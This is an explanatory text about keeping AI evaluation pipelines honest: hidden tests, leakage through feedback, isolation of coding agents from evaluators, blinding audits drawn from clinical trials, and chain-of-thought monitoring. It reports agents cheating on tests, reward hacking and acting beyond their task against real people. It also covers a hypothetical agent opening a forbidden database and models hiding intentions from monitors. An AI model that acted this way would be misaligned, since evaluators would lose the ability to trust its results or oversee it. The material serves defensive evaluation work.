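Dwork and colleagues proposed another method, the *reusable holdout*, for cases where the generator has some visible data as well as a hidden set. In the order-download example, the developer might draw sample customers at random from real orders, show half of them to the coding agent and hide the rest. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each submission's scores on the two sets:

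1. It sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for how many times it will reveal a larger gap.
2. For each submission, it calculates the visible score and the hidden score.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, after adding a little random noise to the threshold, it returns the *visible* score. The generator could already calculate this, so it learns only that the two scores are close.
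4. If the gap is larger, it returns the hidden score with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. Here the noise limits how much any single hidden item can affect the replies, so the generator cannot adapt to individual items.

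Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, all the answers stay within a chosen margin of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of hidden items required grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but it also rises with the budget. The method can therefore handle a very large number of submissions if few of them overfit to the visible set.

In the experiment with random measurements, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the measurements were made informative, the analyst could still find a good predictor. The researchers used 10,000 hidden records and less noise than the proof requires. The formal guarantee requires far more data, about 1.4 million hidden items by the published formula for 100 submissions, a margin of 10 points and a budget of one.

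Both methods assume that the hidden items are a random sample of the cases that matter. If a developer writes a dozen tests by hand, neither method gives a useful guarantee about how the code will handle other customers. With a small test set, it is better to reveal less, by returning only a pass or fail or reporting only new best scores, and to keep some tests for a single final check.

### What written feedback adds

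An evaluator usually explains its grade, and an explanation can reveal much more than a score. Gallego measures the leak in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. After *b* bits of feedback on *n* items, the guaranteed margin at 95% confidence is:

√(((b + 1) × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

Ten one-bit replies about a 1,000-item test give a margin of about 7 points. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write), a 32-token comment could carry about 530 bits. One such comment increases the margin to 43 points, a larger margin than 500 one-bit replies would give.

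The comparison exaggerates the danger of most comments. A sentence that restates the specification uses many tokens but reveals little about the hidden items. Compare two comments on the same fault:

- "The specification requires refunded orders to be clearly marked, and some are not."
- "Customer 14's order from 3 March should read 'partly refunded'."

Feedback that names a missed requirement still leaves the agent to find the fault and make a general fix, whereas feedback that includes a test instance and its answer gives that test away. In Nowicki and Bhat's charging-station brief, the feedback revealed a requirement about sources that the writer's instructions had left out and that should have been in the specification from the start.

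*LeakBench* (2026) offers some evidence that feedback can help without naming the test item. AI agents built models to predict patients' risks, and some used information recorded after the time of the prediction, which a doctor would not have had at that point. In a small experiment with a locally run model, the feedback stated only the principle that such information was off limits, without naming the variables that broke it. The model corrected its choices in all three runs. Neither a bare warning nor a chance to try again without feedback achieved this. Three runs of one model are too few to show how often this will work.

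More rounds of feedback can also give an agent more reason to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. These agents could already see the tests, so the extra cheating did not come from leaked answers.

### When to replace the tests

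Once feedback has revealed a test instance, the developer should move it to the visible set and write a new hidden one. The old test can still catch a fault that returns, but passing it no longer shows that the code works on unfamiliar cases.

A test loses reliability more gradually when the feedback is a score. For a test of *n* yes-or-no items, the square-root formula gives a cautious limit of *n* × (π*d*)² scored submissions to keep the possible inflation below a fraction *d*. If *d* is 5 percentage points, the limit is about 25 submissions for 1,000 items, but only two for 100. The Kaggle results suggest that most tests stay reliable for many more submissions, so a developer who reaches the limit might check the test instead of discarding it.

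To check whether a reused test is still reliable, the developer can run the current artifact once on new items of the same kind. If the artifact does clearly worse on them than on the reused items, the reused test is no longer reliable. The developer should not use the new items for regular feedback, or they will become unreliable too. The final grade should always come from tests that have never produced feedback for that generator.

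Several generators can make a test unreliable sooner than one can. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that when one contestant uses many accounts, the number of test items needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten copies of a coding agent that share what they learn should therefore count as one generator with ten accounts, not as ten independent generators.

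Tests also need replacing as generators improve. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed test stays effective, because stronger models find weaknesses in it that earlier ones missed. Replacements should be hard to guess. Gallego found that hiding a configuration helped little if it came from a short, well-known list, such as the standard lengths of a cryptographic code, because a model could write a special case for every entry. Input sizes of 192 and 1,536 worked better, since the models had prepared for powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024. In the order-download example, a hidden customer with 37 orders and a refund made just before midnight is a better test than one with exactly 10 or 100 orders.

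## Enforcing the barrier with sessions, permissions and third parties

A developer can try to keep a coding agent from seeing hidden tests with methods that range from writing "do not open the tests folder" in the prompt to running the tests on a chip that encrypts its own memory. These methods differ mainly in how much they rely on the good behaviour of an agent that might gain from seeing the tests. Methods of allocation concealment in clinical trials differ in the same way.

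### From an instruction to secure hardware

The table lists seven methods from weakest to strongest. No experiment has compared them all, so the order is based on reasoning about who could break each one. A *sandbox* is a closed-off computing environment in which an agent works.

| Method | What one has to trust | A way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the information | The model will not use what it can read | The information sways the model anyway |
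| Separate session | Nothing else carries over from the old session | Both agents use the same folder or memory |
| Filtered input | The filter recognises everything it should remove | The information appears in different words |
| File and network permissions | The rules cover every route to the information | The developer grants more access than the task needs |
| Checks outside the generator's sandbox | The checking program and its replies | The submitted code reads the tests while it runs |
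| Custody by an independent party | The custodian | The custodian has to reveal the tests to use them |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and the software on the chip | Keys leak, or the software includes code that no outsider has inspected |

Leaving a test file in the coding agent's own folder with an instruction not to open it is like keeping a sealed envelope in a trial recruiter's desk, because the party that could gain from the secret is holding it. File permissions restrict the agent's access to the file, so the barrier doesn't rely only on the agent following the instruction.

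Checks outside the sandbox work more like central allocation, where a trial office registers the patient before it releases the assignment. The coding agent submits its code, the orchestrator saves a copy that the agent can't change, and then another machine runs the tests, as in Ghosh's Truthgate. Both arrangements can still gradually leak information through their replies.

Code creates a further problem because the checker has to run it. If the order-download code and the tests run in the same process, the code may be able to look up the expected answers or overwrite the result. It is safer to run the code in one sandbox, which returns a spreadsheet, and keep the expected spreadsheet in a second sandbox, which compares the two.

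Permissions fail when they are too broad. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes giving agents internet access during a test of their hacking skills so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, far beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

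A model can also serve as the filter. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a pattern, which it credits to Willison, for protecting agents from malicious instructions hidden in documents. A model without tools reads the untrusted text, and a separate model that has tools never sees it. A grading pipeline could treat reviewers' comments similarly, with one model extracting the requirements and the evaluator reading only those. The extracted text should follow a fixed form, since a free-text summary could repeat the opinion the filter was meant to remove.

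The evaluator and the generator may need different safeguards. An evaluator has little reason to look for the author's name, so the main risk is an accidental leak. If the evaluator has no tools, a separate session and a careful filter may be enough. A generator under pressure to pass may go looking for the tests, so they should be stored where it can't access them.

### Noninterference

Permissions control who may open a file, but not what happens to the information afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload its work. Permission to read the key can't ensure that the agent uses the key only for the upload. Similarly, the evaluator in the order-download example has to read the hidden tests, and its permissions will not stop it from quoting customer 14 in its feedback.

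Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a stricter standard called *noninterference*. One party does not interfere with another if nothing the first party does has any effect on what the second can see. Let *w* be any sequence of actions by everyone who uses a system, and let view(*v*, *w*) be what party *v* sees after that sequence. Then *u* does not interfere with *v* if, for every *w*:

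view(*v*, *w*) = view(*v*, *w* with *u*'s actions deleted)

The standard is demanding because it covers even whether a file exists. Suppose one group can create and edit a file and, under the policy, this must not interfere with *v*. If the file did not exist at the start, *v* must always be told that it doesn't exist, whatever the group has done since. A reply of "permission denied" would reveal that somebody had created it. Similarly, a coding agent that can list the tests folder without opening any files may see one named "refund_before_midnight" and learn what to prepare for.

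Goguen and Meseguer wrote the definition for computers but noted that it also applies to entirely manual systems, which would include a trial office with a cabinet of envelopes.

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states its guarantee in terms of probabilities, like the two conditions for a barrier given earlier. The guarantee does not cover what somebody could learn from whether a program finishes.

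Full noninterference between the two agents would make grading impossible, since the generator has to affect the evaluator through the code. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) covers systems in which information may flow only through a named intermediary. The main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message must go through the encryption unit and the address through a bypass, with no other route from the private side to the public side. For such systems, the formula instead deletes only those of *u*'s actions that the intermediary has not acted on since.

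In the order-download example, the intermediary is the orchestrator's filter, and the coding agent's work may affect the evaluator only after passing through it. Rushby points out that specifying what the intermediary must do is a separate problem. Even a filter that forwarded the entire production history would satisfy the rule.

Noninterference also does not cover people who infer forbidden information from information they are allowed to have, as Goguen and Meseguer state. An evaluator makes this kind of inference when it recognises Claude's style in the code, and a generator does so when it reconstructs a test from its scores.

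The two barriers also protect against different things. *SPA* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in agents, distinguishes confidentiality, which keeps sensitive information from unauthorised destinations, from integrity, which keeps untrustworthy information from influencing actions that need reliable input. Hiding tests from the generator protects confidentiality, while hiding authorship from the evaluator is closer to protecting integrity, because the author's name may be public but should not influence the grade.

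*SPA* describes FIDES, a system that labels a model's context by combining the labels of everything the model has read. Under this rule, all feedback from an evaluator that has read the hidden tests counts as secret until something checks it. This includes much feedback that will reveal nothing, but tracking more precisely which inputs influenced which sentence is still an open problem.

### Who can read and write what

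A developer can look for unwanted information routes by listing what each agent may read and write. Under Rushby's rule, one party can interfere with another if it can alter something the other can observe.

| Item | Coding agent | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Read | Read |
| Code | Read and write | Read a copy of the final version |
| Commit messages | Read and write | No access |
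| Logs of the coding agent's work | Read and write | No access |
| Hidden tests | No access | Read |
| Scores | Read, as pass or fail | Write, without reading earlier ones |
| Feedback | Read, after filtering | Write |

The developer writes the specification and the hidden tests. The code, the scores and the feedback are the only items in the table that one agent can write and the other can read. The pipeline needs these three routes between the agents, and the orchestrator can limit what passes along each. Any other route between them is a mistake. The orchestrator can read and write everything, so every barrier in the table depends on its code being correct.

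Commit messages are easy to overlook. Programmers save successive versions of their code in a version-control system such as Git, with a short message describing each change. Suppose the coding agent's software automatically adds a line to each message naming the model. The name could reach the evaluator like this:

1. The coding agent saves its work, and the message ends with "Co-authored by Claude".
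2. The orchestrator deletes the agent's logs, removes names from the filenames and copies the project folder for the evaluator. The copy includes a hidden subfolder in which Git stores every past version and message.
3. The evaluator starts in a new session. Its prompt contains only the specification and the location of the code.
4. To find out what the code is supposed to do, the evaluator runs the command that lists recent changes. The model's name is now in its context.

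The new session and the filtered prompt worked as intended, but neither restricted what the evaluator could find with its tools. The same command would also show how many attempts the coding agent had made, and perhaps a message such as "third try at marking refunds". To prevent this, the orchestrator should export only the final files, without the commit history. Because the orchestrator is an ordinary program, the developer can check this exactly by changing the name in the commit messages and confirming that the evaluator's files stay identical.

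### What agents tell each other

Agents can also leak information by writing too much in their messages to each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured such leaks of private data across 1,000 simulated office tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. In a typical task, the agents had access to 29 private facts but needed only three. A scheduling task might require a patient's name and preferred times, but not a diagnosis. Half the tasks also included an attack, such as a malicious web page.

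Five models, all now old, did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The researchers searched the records for private facts that the task did not require. They looked for planted marker strings and for patterns such as card numbers, and used an LLM judge to catch paraphrases.

With two agents, 27.2% of runs leaked information in the final output, compared with 43.2% for a single agent. But 68.8% leaked information in the messages between the agents, and 46.7% in their shared memory. In 41.7% of runs, an internal channel leaked while the output was clean, so checking only the output would have missed the leak. In one case, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then wrote a harmless appointment confirmation.

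Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, at 3.3% in outputs and 28.1% in messages. In a smaller sample of 100 tasks per model, agents passed unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases.

El Yagoubi and colleagues also compared several defences on a separate set of tasks without attacks.

| Defence | Leaked in final output | Leaked internally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
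| Separate roles | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |

Instructions and separate roles helped with the output but hardly changed what the agents told each other. In another test, on 120 tasks, a filter on the internal channels cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. It also lowered task completion from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required the agents to share private data. The filter had a list of exactly which facts to mask, which a filter meant to remove every clue to authorship would lack. Paraphrase makes filtering harder still. Of the leaks sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases and only 42 were exact markers or recognisable formats.

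The overall leak rate is uncertain. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked through messages. The rate in the main experiment was higher, at 69% without attacks and 66% to 71% with them. Attacks therefore do not explain the difference between the two tests, although El Yagoubi and colleagues say they do. The definition of a leak is also strict, since it includes unnecessary sharing within the system even if no outsider sees the data.

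In *AgentLeak*, internal messages leaked more than outputs for all five models, which is the paper's most important finding for a grading pipeline. Its agents worked together on a task rather than as generator and evaluator, but a coding agent that writes its own handover note could just as easily include its reasoning or its name. The orchestrator should therefore write the note from a fixed template.

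### Two firewalls around a panel of judges

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built barriers in both directions for a small study. Nine models described short animations of two moving triangles. Three LLM judges then rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles and how well it fitted the animation.

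One firewall, enforced in code, kept the tested models from opening any file in the judges' folder or the list that matched model names to code numbers. The other hid model names from the judges, who saw only the code numbers. The software could add results but not overwrite them, so nobody could quietly replace an old score.

The judges could still see each animation's type and what was supposed to be happening in it. This was deliberate, because human raters in the original psychology studies had the same information and needed it to judge whether a description fitted. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose not to call the arrangement double-blind. The judges could also see each model's writing style, which neither firewall hid.

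An audit then found an unintended leak. For each animation, the judges' prompt included an expected range of scores, such as 4 to 5 for intention, taken from the human averages that the researchers planned to compare the models against. The firewalls had worked, but they covered only names and files, so they did not stop the range from reaching the judges. The researchers removed the range and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. On the animations meant to suggest intention, the average intention score fell from 2.46 to 2.31 out of 5. The main conclusion, that the models attributed less intention than typical adults, did not change.

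In 60 of the 324 ratings, the judge came from the same model family as the model it rated. Excluding these ratings did not change the median intention scores. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because the medians were whole numbers and a small bias would probably not have moved them.

### Private prompts on a private model

An independent custodian can keep tests away from a generator's developer until the tests are used. If the generator is a company's private model, the custodian normally has to send the test prompts to the company's servers, where the company could read them. Even if the company sincerely promises not to keep the prompts, it may do so by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on benchmark data. The company could send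 the model to the custodian instead, but then it risks losing its most valuable property.

Trask and colleagues address this with a *secure enclave*, a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against certificates from the chip maker. The procedure has seven steps:

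1. The company prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a rented cloud computer. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party requests the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy version of its model or prompts for the other to practise with.
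5. Both upload their real material. They can black out parts of their code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose in advance, or to both.

The first runs on a private commercial model used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, tested it on prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. Software from the non-profit OpenMined coordinated the runs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation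 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial of the software by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

Trask and colleagues published no safety scores, so the runs show that the procedure is workable but not how safe the model is. They reported a computing overhead of under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

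The runs also required more trust than the seven steps suggest. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company the prompts were meant to be hidden from. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system from its published source, and some of Google's code for running the model was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. None of this suggests that Google read the prompts, but the evaluators relied on Google's good faith as well as on encryption.

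An enclave also does not hide from evaluators which model wrote the responses, and AVERI's staff knew that they were judging Gemini. To blind them, someone else would have to mix Gemini's responses with those of other models and replace the model names with codes before the staff saw them.

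## Testing whether blinding worked

Replacing a model's name with a code does not keep an evaluator blind if other clues reveal which model it is. In clinical trials, assessors and patients often work out which treatment was given without being told. Trialists call this *functional unblinding* when the clue is an effect of the treatment itself.

### How people work out the treatment

Patients' remarks are the main risk to blinding in trials of talking therapy, because patients know whether they are having therapy. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reviewed 52 such trials from leading psychiatry journals. A patient may reveal their treatment by using an idea learned in therapy. If the control arm is on a waiting list, an assessor may learn a patient's arm by seeing them arrive for a session. A questionnaire can also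 reveal the arm if only treated patients have a therapist to rate.

Of the 52 trials, 44 reported blinding their assessors, but only 27 of these described how they kept the assessors blind. Sixteen tried to stop patients from revealing their treatment, usually by asking them not to mention it. Eleven had a plan for an assessor who learned a patient's treatment, such as replacing the assessor or having someone else rate a recording with the revealing parts masked. Eleven of the 27 described only one precaution. Some trials may have done more than they reported, and the review could not show which precautions work.

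In drug trials, a drug's effects can reveal who received it. Yngwe, Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression*, gave 35 patients with no history of psychedelic use either psilocybin, which causes hallucinations, or niacin, a vitamin chosen as an active placebo. A year later, 32 of the 33 patients who answered named their treatment correctly. The doctors who rated the patients' symptoms were supposed to be blind to treatment, but on day eight they guessed correctly for 27 of 34 patients.

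These numbers are not unusual for psychedelics. *Psychedelics 'promising but not prime time,' say researchers* (Giroday, 2026) describes a review of 112 trials, only 33 of which checked whether blinding had worked. Blinding failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca. Weaker effects are harder to identify. In *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, participants guessed after each session whether they had taken a placebo, 10 micrograms of LSD or 20. They were right in 61% of the 20-microgram sessions but only 38% of the 10-microgram sessions, close to the 33% expected by chance.

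*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the success of blinding* (2022) found that blinding in trials of ordinary antidepressants was also unsuccessful on average, among both participants and investigators. Vanderijst, Faillie and colleagues (2026) argue that people often guess the treatment correctly in all kinds of trials, but that researchers outside the psychedelic field rarely check for this.

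### The Bang and James indices

Trialists usually test blinding by asking people to guess the treatment, with "don't know" as an option. *Bang's index*, published in 2004, summarises the answers for one arm:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

If 60 of 100 people in the treatment arm guess correctly, 25 guess wrong, and 15 answer "don't know", the index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. The same answers would result if 35 people knew their treatment, 15 declined to guess, and the other 50 guessed at random, half of them correctly.

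A positive value means correct guesses outnumber wrong ones, and 1 means everyone guessed correctly. Zero means the two are equal in number, as they would be on average with random guessing. A negative value means most guesses were wrong, often because people in the control arm believed they had the real treatment.

*Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing. It also notes that calling an arm "unblinded" above this range means only that people guessed well. With 100 answers, the 95% interval around the example's value of 0.35 runs from about 0.18 to 0.52, so the example is not clearly above the 0.2 cutoff.

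The two arms' blinding indices need to be read together. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) describes an acupuncture trial in which all 42 people who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, for an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture also thought it was real, for an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone in both arms believed they had received real acupuncture, so their guesses revealed little about which treatment they had actually received.

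The *James index*, from 1996, gives one value for the whole trial. Let D be the share of "don't know" answers:

James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × K] / 2

Here K is the share of definite guesses that were wrong, divided by the share expected by chance, minus 1. The index is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone answers "don't know". If both arms in the example have the same shares of correct, wrong and "don't know" answers, D is 0.15. About 29% of the definite guesses are wrong, against 50% expected by chance, so K is −0.41 and the James index is 0.40.

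The two indices treat "don't know" very differently. The table assumes two arms of 100 people with the same pattern of answers.

| Correct / wrong / don't know | Bang's index, each arm | James index |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 25 / 15 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 15 / 0 / 85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the third row, both indices suggest successful blinding, although everyone who guessed was right. Someone who answers "don't know" may still have a good hunch. *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, from a surgical trial with 13 patients in each arm, replaced "don't know" answers with forced guesses. Bang's index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one arm and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. With so few patients, a handful of answers could cause such changes, but changes of this size could also reverse a conclusion about which arm was unblinded.

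### What a correct guess proves

An assessor may guess correctly because the treatment worked, not because information leaked. Suppose 60% of treated patients and 30% of control patients improve. An assessor who sees only the outcomes, and guesses "treated" for everyone who improved and "control" for everyone else, will guess correctly for 60% of the treated patients and 70% of the controls. Bang's index will be 0.20 in the treated arm and 0.40 in the control arm, even though the blinding was perfect.

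Some patients do reason like this. In *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, a trial of a drug for depression, 26 of 39 patients on placebo guessed correctly, 8 guessed wrongly and 5 were unsure, for an index of 0.46. Twenty of the 26 said they had not improved, though eight of these also mentioned having few or no side effects. In the drug arm the index was only 0.07, and 11 of the 18 patients who guessed correctly cited improvement. (The paper describes the placebo result as close to significance, at p = 0.053, but its test counts "unsure" as a wrong guess. Without those answers, 26 of 34 patients were right, and p is about 0.003.)

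Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Blinding in Clinical Trials* that end-of-trial tests cannot reliably distinguish failed blinding from hunches about whether the treatment works. O'Keeffe suggests relying on assessors' reports of having been unblinded instead of their guesses. That avoids the confusion but misses assessors who have picked up a clue without noticing.

Kéri (2026), in *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, recommends asking participants, therapists and raters to guess which treatment was given, reporting blinding indices, and analysing the results separately by guess. The last step can mislead. If people guess "drug" because they feel better, those who guessed "drug" will have better outcomes even if blinding was perfect.

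Earlier versions of CONSORT advocated testing the success of blinding, according to Monaghan and colleagues, but the 2010 version dropped the request, and the 2025 version does not restore it. Hopewell and colleagues explain that patients and care providers often know the outcome by the time they guess the treatment, but ask researchers who run such a test anyway to report it completely, with its limitations.

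The 2025 guidance instead asks authors to describe how they achieved blinding, any known failures, and the risk of unblinding. Only 8% of 300 reports of blinded trials discussed that risk. Hopewell and colleagues add that checking for unblinding before a trial can help, because no outcomes exist yet to influence the guesses.

### Four audits for an evaluator agent

A developer can test an evaluator agent more directly, because the developer can run the same artifact through it many times. Reading the evaluator's explanations is not enough, since judges swayed by labels or stakes often don't mention them. The table separates what researchers have tried from what is only proposed for a working pipeline.

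| Audit | Already tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the evaluator who made the work | Models have identified the authors of prose and code, with very mixed success | Calculating Bang's index for a pipeline's evaluator |
| Swap the labels on identical artifacts | Several experiments with names and "own work" labels | Repeating the test routinely before relying on an evaluator |
| Compare blinded and unblinded scores | Experiments with peers' opinions, reasoning and old scores | Running both versions on a sample of live work |
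| Plant known-bad work | Song planted errors to compare methods of review | Planting the same fault under different labels |

Asking evaluators to guess who produced an output tests whether clues to its author remain. The closest precedent is a 2023 trial with human evaluators, in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a sonographer had made an initial reading. For the 1,740 AI readings, they guessed correctly 557 times and wrongly 427 times, and answered "don't know" 756 times. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues calculate a Bang's index of 0.07 for these readings and 0.09 for the sonographers'. They class both as random guessing, but neither confidence interval includes zero, so the cardiologists probably had a slight clue.

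The developer should ask for the guess in a separate session, so that the question does not draw attention to authorship during grading. Requiring a best guess after any "don't know" also helps. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, one of the three assessors answered "I do not know" every time, so Bang's index could not be calculated for that assessor.

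Quality can confound this test, just as improvement does in a trial. If one model usually writes better code, an evaluator may attribute all good code to it and often be right. Comparing artifacts with similar blind scores reduces the problem. Even then, the guess measures recognition rather than bias, and Li and colleagues found that bias can occur without recognition.

**Swapping labels** avoids the confusion between quality and leakage. Each score can be thought of as:

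score = quality + effect of the label + random variation

Changing the label on an artifact, such as the author's name on a code file, does not change its quality. If the same artifact is scored under two labels, any difference between the scores therefore comes from the labels or from random variation. A clinical trial cannot isolate the label's effect this way, because a patient who takes a drug instead of a placebo may actually get better.

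However, swapping labels only shows how a name would affect the evaluator if it got through. To check whether names do get through, the developer can search the evaluator's complete context for them, or for a unique string planted in the coding agent's log, much as El Yagoubi and colleagues did with private data. This search is the pipeline's equivalent of the record of known unblinding that O'Keeffe prefers, and it also misses subtler clues such as style.

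Comparing blinded and unblinded scores measures the combined effect of everything the barrier removes. A difference is not necessarily bias, because a coding agent's log may lead the evaluator to a real fault and make the unblinded score more accurate. The developer therefore needs some artifacts whose correct grade is known, to check which score is closer. The developer should also run the blinded evaluation twice to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

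**Planting known-bad work** catches an evaluator that passes the other audits by giving everything seven out of ten. It can also reveal favouritism. Suppose a developer plants 100 faults and submits each faulty artifact under two names. The evaluator approves 12 artifacts only under the first name and 2 only under the second, and gives each of the other 86 the same verdict under both names. If the name made no difference, the 14 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

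### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the evaluator of the order-download code, which scores out of ten, favours one model's name over another's. The developer decides in advance that an average shift of 0.3 points would matter. In a pilot, the difference between two scores for the same artifact has a standard deviation of 1 point. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% significance level, the number of artifacts needed is:

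((1.96 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.3)² ≈ 87

Ninety artifacts leave a small margin. Giving each name to a *different* set of artifacts would take far more. If scores vary between artifacts with a standard deviation of 2 points, each name would need about 700. The procedure is then:

1. Collect 90 finished artifacts from different tasks, ranging from good to bad.
2. Make two copies of each that differ only in the author's name.
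3. Score every copy in a fresh session, through the same pipeline that handles real work.
4. Choose one copy of each pair at random and score it again in another fresh session. This brings the total to 270 gradings.
5. Subtract the second name's score from the first name's score for each pair, using only the original gradings, and average the differences.

With 90 pairs, the 95% interval extends about 0.21 points either side of the average:

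| Average difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | Any average shift is probably smaller than 0.3 |
| 0.20 | −0.01 to 0.41 | Inconclusive, so test more artifacts |
| 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.61 | The name affects the score |

Detecting a smaller shift of 0.1 points, about the size of some of Popov's average filename effects, would require roughly 780 artifacts.

A name may raise some scores and lower others, as Popov found, so that the effects cancel out in the average. The repeat gradings from step 4 can reveal this. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1 point under the *same* name but 1.4 points under *different* names, random variation does not explain the whole spread. The extra spread is √(1.4² − 1²), or about 1 point, so the name would be changing individual grades substantially.

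## What a blinded evaluator misses, and revealing information in stages

Blinding sometimes removes evidence that the evaluator needs. Suppose the coding agent is told not to open the shop's live customer database. It opens the database anyway, looks up how real refunds are stored, and writes excellent code for the order download. A blinded evaluator fairly gives the code nine out of ten but misses the breach, because it shows only in the log of the agent's commands, which the evaluator can't see.

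In some tasks, the artifact is identical whether or not the agent cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills by hiding a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system. An agent that breaks into the intended target submits the same string as one that extracts it from the testing software. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat. AISI measured this with an LLM monitor that read each agent's full record of reasoning and actions, and it treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

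### The generator's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text may include a plan to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) had one model monitor another for two kinds of reward hack. The monitor caught 95% of the hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. A blinded evaluator has even less information than the monitor had without the reasoning, because it does not see the actions either.

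OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) made similar comparisons across 13 evaluations. In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. But in one test of whether models change their answers to please the user, the reasoning revealed very little.

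Visible reasoning has since become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

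Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite similar concerns from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They set out five conditions for relying on visible reasoning:

1. The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to do so to solve hard problems.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour that appears in it.
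5. The monitor does better with the reasoning than with the actions alone.

If any of these conditions fails, innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence of good conduct, but a written plan to open the live database is still a good reason to check the log. Davies and Bearman also warn that penalising a model in training for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour. Developers should therefore not reward or punish the content of the generator's reasoning when training it.

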